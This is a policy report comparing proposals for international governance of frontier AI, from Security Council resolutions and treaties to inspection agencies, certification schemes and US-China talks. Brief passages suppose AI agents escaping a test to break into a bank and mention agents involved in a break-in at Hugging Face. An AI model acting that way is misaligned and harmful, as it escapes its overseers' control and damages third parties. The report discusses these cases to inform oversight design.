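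The Security Council is the only UN body that could bind every member state quickly. Under Chapter VII of the Charter, once it determines that something threatens international peace, it can order measures such as trade bans or, as a last resort, authorise military force. The threat can be non-military. In 2014 the Council described the Ebola outbreak in West Africa as a threat to international peace and security, and it could say the same about AI systems that hack hospitals or banks.

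The closest precedent is Security Council Resolution 1540. In February 2004 the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan confessed to passing nuclear technology to other countries, and existing treaties barely covered private smuggling networks like his. That April the Council unanimously ordered all states to make it illegal for non-state actors, such as terrorists, to acquire nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. It also ordered them to secure related materials and control their export. These duties applied to all UN members at once and had no end date. Pakistan, which had a seat on the Council, objected to 15 states legislating for everyone else but voted in favour.

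A similar resolution on AI could require every government to make developers protect their models' weights from theft. It could also criminalise supplying terrorists with a model that helps them build weapons. On an untested reading, Resolution 1540 may already cover some models, since its "related materials" include technology on national control lists that someone could use to design such weapons.

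National authorities would have to enforce any rules, as they do for Resolution 1540. The committee that oversees the resolution collects reports and offers help, but cannot punish a government for having weak laws.

The bigger obstacle is the veto. A resolution needs nine of the Council's 15 votes, and China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States can each block it. All five accepted Resolution 1540, which did not restrict their own nuclear arsenals. They might accept a resolution on terrorists' use of AI for the same reason. The United States and China would be far less likely to accept one that let outsiders inspect or stop their own developers.

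### A framework convention

A framework convention sets out general principles and leaves the details to later agreements, usually called protocols. The ozone treaties began with a 1985 convention that contained few firm duties, and the Montreal Protocol added limits on specific chemicals two years later. This approach suits AI in some ways, because detailed technical rules would go out of date quickly and governments find it easier to agree on principles. However, the detailed protocol may never follow.

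The Council of Europe's AI convention is the main existing example. It opened for signature in Vilnius and requires each party to have measures to identify and reduce AI's risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law (Council of Europe, 2024). These include testing systems before their first use "where appropriate". Each party must also give people a way to complain when AI violates their rights, and consider whether some uses need a moratorium or a ban. These are real duties, but governments could meet them in very different ways.

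For frontier models, the convention's exclusions may matter more than its duties. It does not cover national defence, and parties do not have to apply it to activities that protect their national security. It also excludes research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless the testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. That exception might cover an incident like the summer's break-in at Hugging Face, particularly if the agents could reach people's private data. It probably would not cover a dangerous model that stayed on its developer's computers.

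The convention also does not create an international regulator. Each party reports to a Conference of the Parties within two years of joining and periodically after that. The Conference can make recommendations and help parties settle disputes amicably, but it cannot fine anyone or order a company to do anything. Each party must set up its own independent mechanism for domestic oversight, as CADE's *Council of Europe adopts first-ever international treaty on AI* explains.

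On 28 October 2026 Bosnia and Herzegovina became the second party to ratify the convention, after the EU, according to the Council of Europe's *Recent Changes for Treaties* (2026). The Council of Europe's November list, whose latest entry is from 9 November, shows no other ratifications. Because Bosnia and Herzegovina is a member of the Council of Europe, the convention now needs three more ratifications to enter into force, at least two of them from member states.

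The convention enters into force on the first day of the month following a three-month wait after the fifth ratification, according to the Council of Europe. If the last three states all ratified in December 2026, it would enter into force on 1 April 2027.

Even then, the treaty would change little for the largest American developers. It would apply to them only through the laws of parties that have ratified it, and the law the EU has chosen to implement it, the AI Act, already covers them.

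### An agency like the IAEA

People who want international inspectors for AI often point to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). In 2023, Sam Altman and two colleagues at OpenAI suggested a similar body for the most powerful AI systems. The IAEA's authority depends on a series of legal steps.

1. **Statute.** The IAEA's founding treaty, in force since 1957, allows it to run safeguards, which are checks that states are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. A country does not open all its reactors to inspection just by joining.
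2. **Safeguards agreement.** Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, states without nuclear weapons must sign a separate agreement with the IAEA covering all their nuclear material. They then declare what they have and where it is.
3. **Inspection.** Inspectors compare those declarations with what they find. They weigh and measure material, attach seals and install cameras. They also work with known danger levels, such as eight kilograms of plutonium, roughly the amount at which the IAEA can no longer rule out a bomb. Many states have accepted an additional protocol that gives inspectors access to more places and information.
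4. **Board finding.** Inspectors report problems to the director general, who informs the Board of Governors, made up of 35 member states. The Board can find that a state has broken its agreement and tell it to put things right.
5. **Referral.** The Board reports the violation to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions. The IAEA itself can do little more than cut off its own assistance and suspend the state's membership rights.

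Iran's case shows how slowly enforcement through the Security Council can move. The IAEA first reported in June 2003 that Iran had failed to declare nuclear material and activities. The IAEA's Board found Iran in non-compliance in September 2005 and reported it to the Security Council the following February. The Council imposed sanctions in December 2006, three and a half years after the first report. By comparison, AI developers now release new frontier models every few months.

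#### What inspectors could check

The nuclear comparison works best for computing power. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's brief *Verification of Frontier AI* points out that frontier models need huge numbers of chips, which are easier to detect and count than data or algorithms. One company, TSMC, makes about 90 percent of the most advanced chips. The brief describes a system in which developers would notify their government or an international body before a large training run, and the data centre's owner would check the notice before supplying the computing power. The board considers this technically feasible, although a developer could try to avoid some checks by renting computers in another country.

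But counting chips does not reveal what a model can do, because two models trained with the same computing power can have quite different abilities and safeguards. Eight kilograms of plutonium, by contrast, is dangerous whoever owns it. The UN Scientific Advisory Board says that many properties of frontier models are hard to verify even for their developers, and that current techniques cannot reliably prove a model's inner workings to anyone else. An inventory check that would reveal stolen plutonium would also miss the theft of a model's weights, because a thief can copy them and leave the original in place.

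Inspectors would also need access to valuable secrets. The brief suggests confidential computing, in which a developer supplies a secret model, the inspectors supply secret tests, and both see only the results. The advisers doubt that this would be secure against every government. They are also unsure about chips with built-in monitoring. Experts' estimates for these chips range from two years and tens of millions of dollars to impossible.

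Better technology could solve some of these problems, but inspectors would still need to know what counts as a violation. The NPT specifically prohibits turning nuclear material into weapons, whereas no treaty yet defines a forbidden AI model.

#### Who would face inspection

The NPT imposes full inspections on states without nuclear weapons, while the five nuclear powers it recognises accept inspections only at sites they offer. An AI agency would need to do almost the reverse and inspect the leading AI states first, because they have the most capable models. The United States and China accepted a nuclear system that largely exempted them, which is poor evidence that they would accept AI inspections aimed at them. If the agency did find a violation, either country could veto UN Security Council sanctions.

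An agency could still be useful without sanctions. Governments might accept inspections to see what others were doing, and the UN Scientific Advisory Board lists this kind of confidence-building among the purposes of verification. The IAEA also started with modest powers. It existed for 13 years before the NPT came into force and gave it a much larger job.

Any such treaty would need a rule for members that want to leave. The NPT requires only three months' notice. North Korea announced its withdrawal in January 2003 and tested a nuclear device in 2006. Campaigners against superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, have drafted a stricter rule. Article XV of the *If Anyone Builds It* draft would require 12 months' notice, during which the departing state would help inspectors certify that it could not build dangerous AI afterwards. The rule addresses the right problem, but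 it relies on the cooperation of a government that has just decided to leave.

### The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models

On 21 September 2026, 22 leaders and ministers from 20 countries and the European Commission published a joint appeal for stronger oversight of frontier AI. The countries included Germany, Canada, Kenya, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates. The appeal, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), is on the website of the President of the Republic of Finland.

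The leaders want companies to adopt transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before release and independent evaluators who have enough access to judge the risks. They ask governments to coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and help every region get access to trusted evaluation. They also ask UN member states to build on existing mechanisms and "explore creating an international institution" that would set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI systems cross certain capability thresholds.

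This is a request to consider an institution, and the text does not specify its legal form. "Enable verification" could describe a body that publishes standards and calls meetings, which a General Assembly resolution could create. It could also describe a body with a right to enter data centres, which would need a treaty, or at least the consent of each host state.

The Call also leaves open who would choose the thresholds, who would decide that a model had crossed one and what would happen next. Convening states is a much weaker power than stopping a company. Similarly, the WHO's director general can declare an international health emergency and recommend measures, but governments can ignore the advice, as many did when they closed their borders during the Covid-19 pandemic. An AI body that could only call a meeting might still speed up a response, especially if developers had to report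 incidents to it. The Call mentions shared reporting but does not say who would have to report.

The same uncertainty affects the leaders' request to companies for mandatory testing, because a company can promise to test its own models but only a government can make testing compulsory.

None of the Security Council's five permanent members was among the original signatories. The President of the Republic of Finland says the statement remains open to other leaders, so this could change. Without the United States or China, the signatories could found an organisation, bind themselves and regulate access to their own markets, but they could not give the organisation authority over a laboratory in California or Hangzhou.

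### What WAICO's members have agreed to

WAICO is further along than the institution described in the Call, because its founders have already signed a treaty. Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) adds Georgia, Tanzania and Dominica to the signatories from late July. Some countries support more than one initiative. Georgia has also signed the Council of Europe convention, and Kazakhstan, Kenya and South Africa are WAICO signatories whose leaders endorsed the Call.

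Magliveras goes through the agreement article by article. Article 2 gives WAICO four purposes, which are to make human-centred AI available to all, expand cooperation in a fair and non-discriminatory environment, narrow the gap in access to AI, and address its risks collectively. Article 3 limits the organisation to civilian AI and lists its functions:

- matching members that need AI products or services with members that can supply them
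- helping countries build AI skills and capacity
- aligning members' AI strategies, governance rules and technical standards
- supporting joint research and open-source AI
- promoting global governance and convergence with the UN's work
- cooperating with other international organisations

The agreement creates two organs, a Council and a Secretariat. The Council makes the decisions, by consensus where possible. It also approves new members and can set up subsidiary bodies. A member can leave by giving at least a year's notice.

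WAICO's members pay annual contributions on a scale based on that of the Universal Postal Union, the UN agency for mail. The Union's scale has ten classes, plus one for the least developed countries. WAICO can also accept money from other governments, international organisations, companies and individuals if the Council approves and the money does not distort WAICO's purposes. It may also earn revenue from cooperative projects, which Magliveras takes to mean that it could sell services.

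The agreement needs only three ratifications to enter into force. EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026) reports that the Standing Committee of China's legislature approved ratification. China's was still the only ratification known in early December. Two more would be enough to start the organisation, even if the other 35 founders took years to follow. Until then, those founders would have no duty to pay contributions or carry out the Council's decisions.

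These provisions do not give WAICO the power to inspect or fine developers, or to stop the release of a model. The Council can decide internal matters such as the budget, but the listed functions are all forms of cooperation. Magliveras nevertheless thinks WAICO could produce legally binding principles and guidelines without a new treaty. If it did, he argues, the UN would find it hard to exclude WAICO from UN discussions on AI.

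The law on implied powers makes it doubtful that WAICO could issue binding rules, because it would have to show that they were essential to its functions. Its best argument would be that it cannot align members' governance rules without them, but the ITU has aligned telecommunications standards for decades mostly through voluntary recommendations. Members could later give WAICO the power to make binding rules through an amendment or a protocol. China could then apply the rules to its own developers through Chinese law. The rules would affect American developers mainly when they sold to member countries that had written them into their own laws.

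## Could a smaller group of states govern AI without a universal treaty?

A small group of states could control most frontier AI development if it included both the United States and China. A group without them could do little more than set conditions for selling AI in its own markets, as the EU already does.

### The case for starting small

Most frontier developers are American or Chinese, and they depend on advanced chips from a supply chain that runs through only a few countries. American companies design most of the chips, TSMC makes them in Taiwan, and the Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the machines that print their finest circuits. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) points out that the United States, Japan and the Netherlands had already restricted sales of AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China. The three countries did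 this by changing their own export rules, without a treaty.

A few governments can also agree faster than 193. In July 1989 the G7 created the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) to fight money laundering. The FATF published 40 detailed recommendations within a year, while the UN's cybercrime convention took five years.

A small group can also pressure countries outside it. If the largest markets buy AI only from countries with adequate safety rules, other governments have a commercial reason to adopt those rules, but they would have had no part in writing them.

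G7 leaders discussed a "trusted partners" scheme in June 2026, according to iTnews' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI*. Several AI developers have called for a coalition led by the United States.

### Certifying countries

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposed an International AI Organization (IAIO) that would certify countries instead of companies. National regulators would supervise developers, and the IAIO would check whether the regulators were doing their job. Two of the twelve authors worked at Microsoft, which such a system would regulate.

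To pass, a country would need a licensing law. One version in the proposal has three licences:

- **Models.** A developer would need a licence for any model trained with more than about 10<sup>24</sup> computing operations, and would have to describe its data, methods and hardware to the regulator beforehand.
- **Companies.** A developer that does large training runs would have to show that its systems are secure and that it has followed the rules in the past.
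- **Data centres.** An operator with more than about 1,000 advanced chips would have to account for them and could not rent them to unlicensed developers.

The figures were examples that regulators were expected to adjust as training became more efficient. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, ten times as many.

The table follows two hypothetical applicants, Kenya and a Gulf state with large data centres.

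| Stage | Kenya | Gulf state |
|---|---|---|
| National law | Licenses large training runs, developers and data centres | Lets any company rent its data centres |
| Supervision | Asks IAIO staff to check companies, because it has few specialists, and punishes violations itself | Relies on what the data centres choose to report |
| Audit | The IAIO finds that the law meets the standard and that Kenya enforces it | The IAIO refuses a certificate and offers help with a new law |
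| Trade | Members buy Kenyan AI products and may sell Kenya advanced chips | Members block products that rely on AI from the Gulf state and stop selling it chips |
| Afterwards | The IAIO audits Kenya again from time to time | The Gulf state changes its law and reapplies, or trades with non-members |

Pressure would probably reach the Gulf state first through its customers. An American developer that trained a model there could not sell it in member countries, so it would have a strong reason to train elsewhere. Kenya's certificate would be less valuable than it looks, because members could still refuse to sell Kenya chips for other reasons, such as national security.

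National governments would hold all the legal authority in this system. The IAIO could report that the Gulf state had failed, but Japanese law would keep the Gulf state's products out of Japan. For this reason, the IAIO could start without a treaty. It would also see fewer commercial secrets than an agency like the IAEA, since American officials, rather than international inspectors, would visit OpenAI.

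#### Would the trade restrictions be legal?

World Trade Organization (WTO) rules limit how far countries can discriminate between trading partners, but they do not rule out every import ban. A 1989 American law banned shrimp imports from countries that the US government had not certified as protecting sea turtles from fishing nets. India, Malaysia, Pakistan and Thailand complained to the WTO. In 1998 its Appellate Body accepted that such a ban could be legal but ruled against the United States, partly because it had negotiated seriously with some countries and not with others. After the United States changed its approach, the WTO upheld the ban in 2001. IAIO members would therefore have a stronger legal case if they offered every country the same terms and a real chance to meet them.

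AI would be much harder to stop at a border than shrimp. A German insurer might use software from a Canadian company whose programmers relied on a model trained in the Gulf state, and the insurer might not know about the model. Trager and colleagues accept that export-control systems would have to change to cover software.

#### Aviation and money laundering

The proposal borrows from two existing systems that work roughly like this. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) audits how well countries supervise their airlines, and national authorities decide what to do about the results. In 2015 an ICAO audit found serious weaknesses in Thailand's aviation regulator. Japan and South Korea blocked new flights by Thai airlines, and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) later barred them from starting new services to the United States. Thailand created a new regulator and re-examined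 its airlines, and ICAO withdrew its warning in 2017. The FAA, which does its own assessments, did not lift its restriction until 2025.

The FATF does something similar for finance:

1. Assessors from other countries check whether a country has the right laws and whether those laws work in practice. They score the results against the 40 recommendations and 11 practical outcomes.
2. A country that does badly usually gets a year to improve.
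3. If it doesn't improve enough, the FATF can put it on a public "grey list" with a plan of reforms to complete.
4. The FATF puts the worst cases on a "black list" and asks all countries to take precautions against them, which can include restricting financial dealings.

The FATF has no treaty and cannot fine anyone, but banks and investors watch its lists. In a 2021 International Monetary Fund working paper, Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold estimated that grey-listing reduced the money flowing into a country by an average of 7.6 percent of its GDP. Pakistan spent four years on the grey list and completed 34 reforms to get off it.

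*International Institutions for Advanced AI* ranks these audits as more intrusive than countries reporting on themselves, as they do under the Paris climate agreement, but less intrusive than inspecting data centres would be.

#### If a leading state refuses

Certification works best when large countries enforce rules against smaller ones. Thailand, for example, needed foreign airports more than Japan needed Thai airlines. In AI, the countries whose compliance matters most also have the most market power. If the United States refused to join, members could in theory stop buying American models, but the suspension of Fable 5 in June 2026 showed how quickly this would hurt their own companies and cyber-defences.

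Trager and colleagues considered strengthening the system by requiring each member to write the trade restrictions into its own law as a condition of certification. Violators would then be punished automatically, so governments would need political will to prevent the punishment, rather than to impose it as they usually do. But if a major country left, the others would have to apply the restrictions to it or lose their own certificates. If the United States left, for example, Canada would have to stop buying American AI. Canada would more likely leave too or demand a weaker rule, and Trager and colleagues acknowledge that the departure of a few key markets could start a chain reaction.

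The proposal would give the most advanced AI states more say in running the IAIO, as the IAEA does for countries with advanced nuclear technology by reserving board seats for them. This might persuade the United States and China to join, but it would also give the states with the most to lose from strict standards more influence over those standards. The proposal also called for governments to agree on the organisation's structure within six months of a global summit. More than three years and several AI summits later, governments have not created it.

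### Canada's Technology Stability Board

Canada's idea has more political support than the IAIO but is much less detailed. In September 2026, Prime Minister Mark Carney, who chaired the Financial Stability Board (FSB) from 2011 to 2018, said that a global "technology stability" body modelled on the FSB would make sense. On 22 September, his AI minister, Evan Solomon, discussed the idea with other G7 ministers and said the new body would evaluate AI models before their release, according to The Canadian Press' *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* (2026). Solomon had also raised AI safety with other G20 countries.

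The next day, reporters asked whether Canada was leading the effort. Solomon pointed to domestic legislation and to $150 million for the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio's work on safer AI (The Canadian Press, *AI minister says Canada working ‘alongside’ partners on AI safety*, 2026). In November, Carney called the lack of global governance an "enormous risk" (Euronews, *Carney warns lack of global governance on AI an ‘enormous risk’*, 2026). On 3 December, Solomon was still arguing that governments needed to set something up very quickly (Karadeglija, *AI minister says need for global tech stability board is urgent*, 2026).

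#### How the Financial Stability Board works

The Financial Stability Board brings together finance ministries, central banks and financial regulators from 24 countries and territories and the EU. Its charter is "not intended to create any legal rights or obligations", but members commit to adopting international financial standards and to letting other members review their progress. They decide by consensus.

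In November 2015, for example, the Financial Stability Board (FSB) published a standard that called for the world's biggest banks to hold enough debt that could absorb their losses if they failed, so that taxpayers would not have to rescue them again. No bank had to obey the FSB, but the US Federal Reserve turned the standard into an American rule in December 2016. The EU passed its version in 2019 and China issued one in 2021. The FSB published reports on which members had adopted the standard, and officials from countries that fell behind had to explain themselves to their colleagues.

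This is slow, even when members agree. In 2020 the G20 adopted a plan, coordinated by the FSB, to make international payments cheaper and faster. Six years later, the FSB's *Further work by jurisdictional authorities and private sector necessary* (2026) still said meaningful progress would depend on national authorities and private companies.

The FSB can share information much faster than it can change rules. In April 2026 it was collecting its members' views on the risks of Anthropic's Mythos model so that regulators elsewhere could judge the danger of cyberattacks on banks (Claims Journal, 2026). By August its chair, Andrew Bailey, was urging governments to support the safe release of frontier models as a priority (FSB, 2026), but the FSB could only look for steps within its own mandate.

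#### What an AI version could do

Solomon describes a board that evaluates AI models. That goes beyond the Financial Stability Board, the template Carney named, which does not inspect banks. Canada could build either kind of body, and the two would be quite different.

If an AI board closely copied the Financial Stability Board (FSB), national institutes would test the models. The board would agree on common tests, compare the results and review whether each government acted on them. It might also publish a list of developers that need extra precautions, as the FSB does for the largest banks. The evaluation network already connects the testing institutes, so the board would mainly contribute by involving ministers and regulators with legal powers.

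A board that tested models itself would need its own experts and access to unreleased models. Developers could give access voluntarily, as they do to the UK's AI Security Institute, or members could require it by law. Either way, only a national government could delay a release, unless national law gave the board's verdict legal force. Solomon has not said whether a failed test would keep a model off the market.

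Countries outside the board would get some protection without doing anything. If testers found that a model could help people attack hospitals and the developer fixed it, hospitals in Bangladesh would benefit as much as those in Canada. But Bangladesh could not decide what the testers looked for, and its government might not see the results. Bangladesh could also come under pressure to adopt the board's standards. The IMF and World Bank already use international financial standards when they assess countries that have no seat on the FSB.

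The United States may not want to take part. AFP's *Trump rejects international regulation of AI* (2026) reports that President Trump rejected such regulation in a speech to the UN on 22 September, the day Solomon spoke to his G7 colleagues. The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026) reports that Trump also gathered top technology executives that month to sign an agreement focused mainly on self-regulation. The other G7 members could still test models sold in their own countries. That would cover most American frontier models, since few developers would give up the European, Japanese, British and Canadian markets all at once.

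If a group of states governs AI without the United States, its members could become reluctant to apply the rules they agreed on, as has happened in banking. Regulators agreed on the last part of the Basel III rules for bank capital in 2017, but no treaty required states to adopt it. By mid-2025 the United States had not done so, and the EU and the UK had postponed parts of their own versions, largely because they worried that their banks would be at a disadvantage. France or Canada could have the same worry about their own AI companies if American developers did not have to pass comparable tests.

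### An agreement between the United States and China

The smallest useful group is the United States and China. If they agreed on limits and enforced them, those limits would cover almost every frontier developer. The two countries met three times in 2026, but their agreements so far are modest.

Trump and Chinese President Xi Jinping discussed AI in Beijing in May and signed nothing (Stan, *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*, 2026). They met again in Washington in September. Xi called for AI to remain under human control, while Trump resisted new curbs (The Business Times, *'Under human control'*, 2026).

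Accounts of the September result differ. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) describes an agreement to create a channel on AI safety. The White House also said the leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence". Mills (2026), in *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement*, says only that the two sides would continue a dialogue and discuss a way to notify each other of incidents. The US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said there were "no specific new AI developments".

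At the third meeting, in Shenzhen on 19 November, the leaders agreed to establish "minimum guardrails", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI* (2026). Just before the meeting, the United States had tightened its limits on chip exports to China. The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither government has explained how this would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

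#### What is in writing

Trump and Xi signed nothing in May, and the September summit ended without a binding agreement on AI, as Mills reports. Trump said he and Xi had discussed superintelligence in Shenzhen, but he did not define the term, according to BigGo Finance. Bessent described the military agreement in a television interview, which is weaker evidence of a commitment than a text published by both governments.

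An unwritten agreement can bind a country. In 1919 Norway's foreign minister told a Danish diplomat that Norway would make no difficulties over Denmark's claim to Greenland, and in 1933 the Permanent Court of International Justice ruled that this bound Norway. But the minister was answering a specific request about a specific territory. "Minimum guardrails" and "involved" are much vaguer. "Involved" describes both an officer who approves a list of a thousand targets in ten minutes and one who spends an hour on each target.

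The November statements are also less definite than an earlier commitment from November 2024, when President Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The White House included that commitment in its written summary of the meeting. It was not a treaty either, but it named one decision and left less room for argument. Bessent's version covers far more military activity, so it is more important that the two governments set out in writing what it requires.

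#### Consequences for other countries

A proper agreement would leave legal authority with the two governments. Each would use its own laws to control its companies and armed forces, and neither could inspect the other's laboratories without permission.

Even a notification channel could be valuable. If an American AI agent escaped from a test and broke into a Chinese bank's systems, officials in Beijing might take it for a deliberate attack. A call from Washington could prevent a dangerous response. The United States and the Soviet Union made a similar agreement in 1971, promising to tell each other at once about any accident that might set off a nuclear weapon.

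An agreement between two countries would give other countries no right to notice and no vote on which models were too dangerous, so a bank in Brazil, for instance, might not be notified. Those countries could gain a lot from limits on the most capable models, but the two powers could also agree to protect their own lead. For example, they might restrict the export of models they considered too powerful while continuing to build them at home. France would have no duty to follow such an agreement, though a French developer that relied on American chips might have little choice.

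A two-country agreement would also collapse if either side stopped cooperating, because the other would have little reason to accept limits alone and no third country could replace the one that left. Chip restrictions make a withdrawal more likely, since each side may suspect that the other wants safety rules mainly to slow it down.

The nuclear test ban shows how a small agreement can grow. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain negotiated a treaty against nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, then opened it to all states. More than 120 countries eventually joined. France and China refused, and China kept testing in the atmosphere until 1980. By then the largest testers had long been testing underground, so the treaty had achieved a good deal without France and China.

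### Rules for countries that had no say

At a special summit on AI safety in Barbados on 23 November 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres argued for involving all countries from the start. He asked member states to begin talks on a multilateral framework and called AI "the biggest transfer of power in the history of humankind", according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). He also said that countries exposed to the technology should have a voice in decisions about it (EconoTimes' *UN chief calls for global oversight of artificial intelligence* (2026)). On this view, a small group of states would be illegitimate even if it wrote good rules, because it would impose them on people it did not represent.

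Supporters of small groups reply that others can join later. Trager and colleagues suggest starting with a few countries and expanding, partly because governments stuck in global talks may compromise if they see that others can go ahead without them. The FATF's record supports part of this reply.

The FATF began with 16 members. In June 2000 it published a list of 15 "non-cooperative" countries and territories, none of them members. They included Russia, Israel, Dominica and Niue, a Pacific island with about 2,000 people. Russia reformed its laws, left the list in 2002 and joined the FATF in 2003. Israel joined in 2018. China, India and Indonesia are now members, and more than 200 countries and territories have committed to its recommendations.

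But the FATF's standards have spread much faster than its membership. It still has only about 40 members, and they make the final decisions. Most other countries belong to one of nine regional bodies, which can take part in FATF meetings but give each country much less influence than a seat of its own. The FSB developed similarly. It grew out of a forum that the G7 created in 1999, and large developing countries such as Brazil and India got seats only in 2009, after a financial crisis had made their cooperation hard to do without. About 70 other jurisdictions take part through regional groups that discuss the FSB's work but do not make its decisions.

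The FATF has also been gentler with its most powerful member. Its assessors found in 2006 and again in 2016 that the United States did too little to identify the real owners of companies, which criminals can use to hide money, but the FATF never put it on the grey list. The United States eventually passed a law to fix the problem, and the FATF raised its rating in 2024. But in March 2025 the US Treasury exempted American companies from the law's main reporting requirement. Membership alone doesn't explain the lenient treatment, since Turkey and South Africa were members when the FATF grey-listed them.

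Wide coverage also doesn't guarantee that rules work. The FATF reported in 2022 that 76 percent of countries had satisfactory laws, up from 36 percent in 2012, but that most countries were much less effective at stopping money laundering. A government threatened with a listing can pass a law fairly quickly, but training investigators and winning cases takes years. A country could similarly copy an AI licensing law to keep its access to chips, without having anyone who could tell whether a developer's safety tests were any good.

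The FATF tried to answer some of these complaints in 2024 by changing its listing criteria to put less pressure on the poorest countries. But it still admits new members partly according to the size of their economies and banking sectors, so Dominica, which was on the first list, is unlikely ever to qualify.

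## How are developing and smaller states represented now, and does a seat give them influence?

Almost every developing country now has a seat in at least one international forum on AI, if only at the UN. Far fewer have the specialists, evidence and computing power to change what those forums decide.

### How many countries take part

In 2024 a United Nations advisory body counted how many countries had joined seven prominent AI initiatives outside the UN. Seven countries were in all of them, 68 were in some, and 118, mostly in the global South, were in none.

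The figure of seven was almost inevitable, because one of the initiatives was a statement by G7 ministers, which only the seven G7 countries could join. The figure of 118 also depends on what the advisory body counted. It left out UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on the ethics of AI and two General Assembly resolutions from 2024, according to a footnote in Digital Watch's *Governing AI for Humanity*. Nearly every country had helped adopt at least one of those, so including them would have brought the 118 close to zero. The count was still a fair measure of which countries took part in agreements that governments made outside the UN.

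The count of 118 countries outside the sampled AI initiatives is now out of date. WAICO had 38 founding members by November 2026, and the first 29 included 10 African and 12 Asian countries, according to AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026). At least five of the founders (Brazil, China, Indonesia, Russia and South Africa) were not among the 118, because they belong to the G20, whose AI principles were in the sample. So at most 33 of the 118 can have gained their first membership through WAICO. The other 85 or more would still be outside, except for those that signed declarations at later AI summits.

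The UN's meetings reach more countries. Delegations from 163 countries, including over 60 ministers, attended the first Global Dialogue in July 2026, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* describes it as the first international AI forum where all 193 member states sat at the same table. All 193 could have attended, but by the co-chairs' figures about 30 did not.

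Governments are more interested in AI than they used to be. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) notes that speakers raised AI in 128 of the 194 statements in the General Assembly's annual debate in September 2026, up from five delegations four years earlier.

### What the institutions emphasise

A country can attend a meeting whose agenda has little to do with its needs. Guey and colleagues tried to measure this in a June 2026 draft study of fifteen AI institutions and instruments. They chose prominent examples from four groups: Western and like-minded bodies, UN bodies, regional strategies from the global South, and projects led by China or its partners.

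Besides noting who could join, the researchers gave each founding document 0, 0.5 or 1 for its emphasis on each of seven kinds of principle. Five of these went into an index:

orientation = (sovereignty + development + openness) − (rights + safety)

Institutions that lean towards rights and safety have negative scores, and those that lean towards sovereignty and development have positive ones. The EU's AI Act scored −2 and the Council of Europe convention −1.5. The UN Panel and Global Dialogue, which the researchers treated as one case, scored 0, and WAICO scored +2.

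The researchers found that institutions that select members by shared values also tend to put rights and safety first. In their analysis, only WAICO and a 2023 Chinese declaration combined membership open to every state with a clear emphasis on sovereignty and development. They concluded that WAICO would fill a gap left by existing organisations.

The index makes this gap look clearer than it is. It adds three scores and subtracts only two, so a document that fully emphasised all five principles would score +1 and appear to favour development. UNESCO's recommendation, which is open to every state, scored +1. The researchers describe it as near the centre, yet they place the OECD's principles, at −1, firmly on the rights-and-safety side. If they had treated the two scores alike, UNESCO's recommendation would be in the supposedly empty space with China's projects.

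Fifteen cases are also a small sample, and nobody has tested whether other researchers would give the same scores. WAICO was scored from China's proposal and got only one point out of five for organisational features such as a budget and voting rules, but the agreement that countries signed in July covers most of those features.

The researchers predicted that WAICO would attract mainly developing countries and share few members with the Global Partnership on AI, a group launched in 2020 by mostly rich democracies. The predictions look right so far, although Brazil and Serbia belong to both groups. Neither prediction concerns how much influence WAICO's members will have.

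### What turns a seat into influence

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate science for governments, has dealt with this problem for decades. Every UN member can join it on equal terms. But in 2011 Alvin Ho-Lem and two colleagues found that about 45 percent of countries, all of them developing, had no author on any of its first four major reports.

The IPCC has since recruited much more widely. Developing countries and former communist economies supplied 44 percent of the lead authors and editors for its sixth assessment, and 51 percent of those it chose in 2025 for the seventh. These countries have more than 80 percent of the world's people, so they are still underrepresented relative to their population.

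Nationality is only a rough measure of whose ideas get into a report. A 2016 study by Esteve Corbera and colleagues found that American and British institutions dominated the training of the researchers who wrote the IPCC's 2014 report on cutting emissions. A panel whose members studied in the same few departments could share assumptions that a table of nationalities would not reveal, although an economist from Ghana with a London doctorate may still know far more about Ghana than a British colleague.

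Authors also need research to assess. In 2021 Max Callaghan and colleagues used machine learning to sort about 100,000 studies of climate impacts, and found strong evidence almost twice as often for high-income countries as for low-income ones. Appointing another author from Mali would not fill that gap if nobody had studied climate impacts there. AI has a similar problem. According to Hossain (2026), in *UN Artificial Intelligence Panel Launches Report Ahead of Global Conference*, the UN Panel warned in its July report that countries without scientific evidence to inform their policies will be at a greater disadvantage.

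#### Enough people, for long enough

Small delegations often can't attend everything that matters to them. More than 3,000 people and 1,000 organisations took part in the Global Dialogue over two days, so a delegation of two would have missed most of it. Diana Panke, a political scientist who studies small states in international negotiations, has found that governments with few staff often stay silent or skip talks. They do better when they concentrate on a few priorities.

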